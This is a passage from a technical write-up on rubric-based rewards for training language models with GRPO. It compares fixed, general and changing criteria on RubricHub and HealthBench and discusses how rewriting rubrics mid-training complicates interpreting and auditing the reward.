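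| Precision criteria | RubricHub, Mahmoud instructions | HealthBench, Mahmoud instructions | RubricHub, OnlineRubrics instructions | HealthBench, OnlineRubrics instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 44.0% | 63.4% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Per-prompt, fixed | 20.7% | 32.6% | 88.6% | 80.3% |
| Per-prompt, rewritten at each step | 14.3% | 14.0% | 65.2% | 53.4% |

The policy trained on criteria that kept changing came last in all four comparisons, and the one trained on general criteria came first in three. This is unusually direct evidence, because the rest of the reward has the same form in every run. It applies only to the precision part of the reward, since all three policies also trained on per-prompt coverage rubrics. The results also depend heavily on how the evaluator is instructed. The policy trained on fixed per-prompt criteria won 20.7% of comparisons under one set of instructions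 and 88.6% under the other, so neither figure alone reliably measures quality.

Changing the criteria doesn't disrupt GRPO within a step, since all the responses to a prompt are scored on the same list. But it makes the reward hard to interpret across steps. A score of 0.7 at step 500 may reflect a harder rubric than 0.7 at step 100, and a falling score may mean either a worse policy or stricter criteria. A trainer therefore needs a fixed test to tell whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues add that criteria drawn from the policy's responses can only address behavior that has already appeared, and that some updates may have reinforced it by then.

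Auditing also becomes harder. In the everyday-prompt experiment with OnlineRubrics, o3-mini wrote about eight new criteria for each of 1,500 prompts on each of three passes, or roughly 36,000 in total, more than twice the 15,528 that people wrote. Each new criterion affects an update moments later, so nobody can review it first.

When a rubric changes during training, an auditor who wanted to know what the policy had learned from would also need every version of the rubric, not only the final one, and the steps at which each applied. *MetaRubric* started from physicians' wording and reworded 45.2% of its 10,448 HealthBench criteria during training. Retraining Qwen3-4B from the start on the finished rubrics raised its HealthBench-Hard score only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method. On a dental imaging test, the finished rubrics recovered about a fifth of the full method's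 gain. Both scores were below those from ordinary GRPO. The paper suggests that the policy learns partly from the order of the changes.

Rubric Dropout largely avoids this problem, even though its active criteria change constantly. The full list of criteria stays fixed, and the prompt's identifier and the step number determine which ones it hides. Anyone with the rubric and the code can reconstruct the reward for any update.
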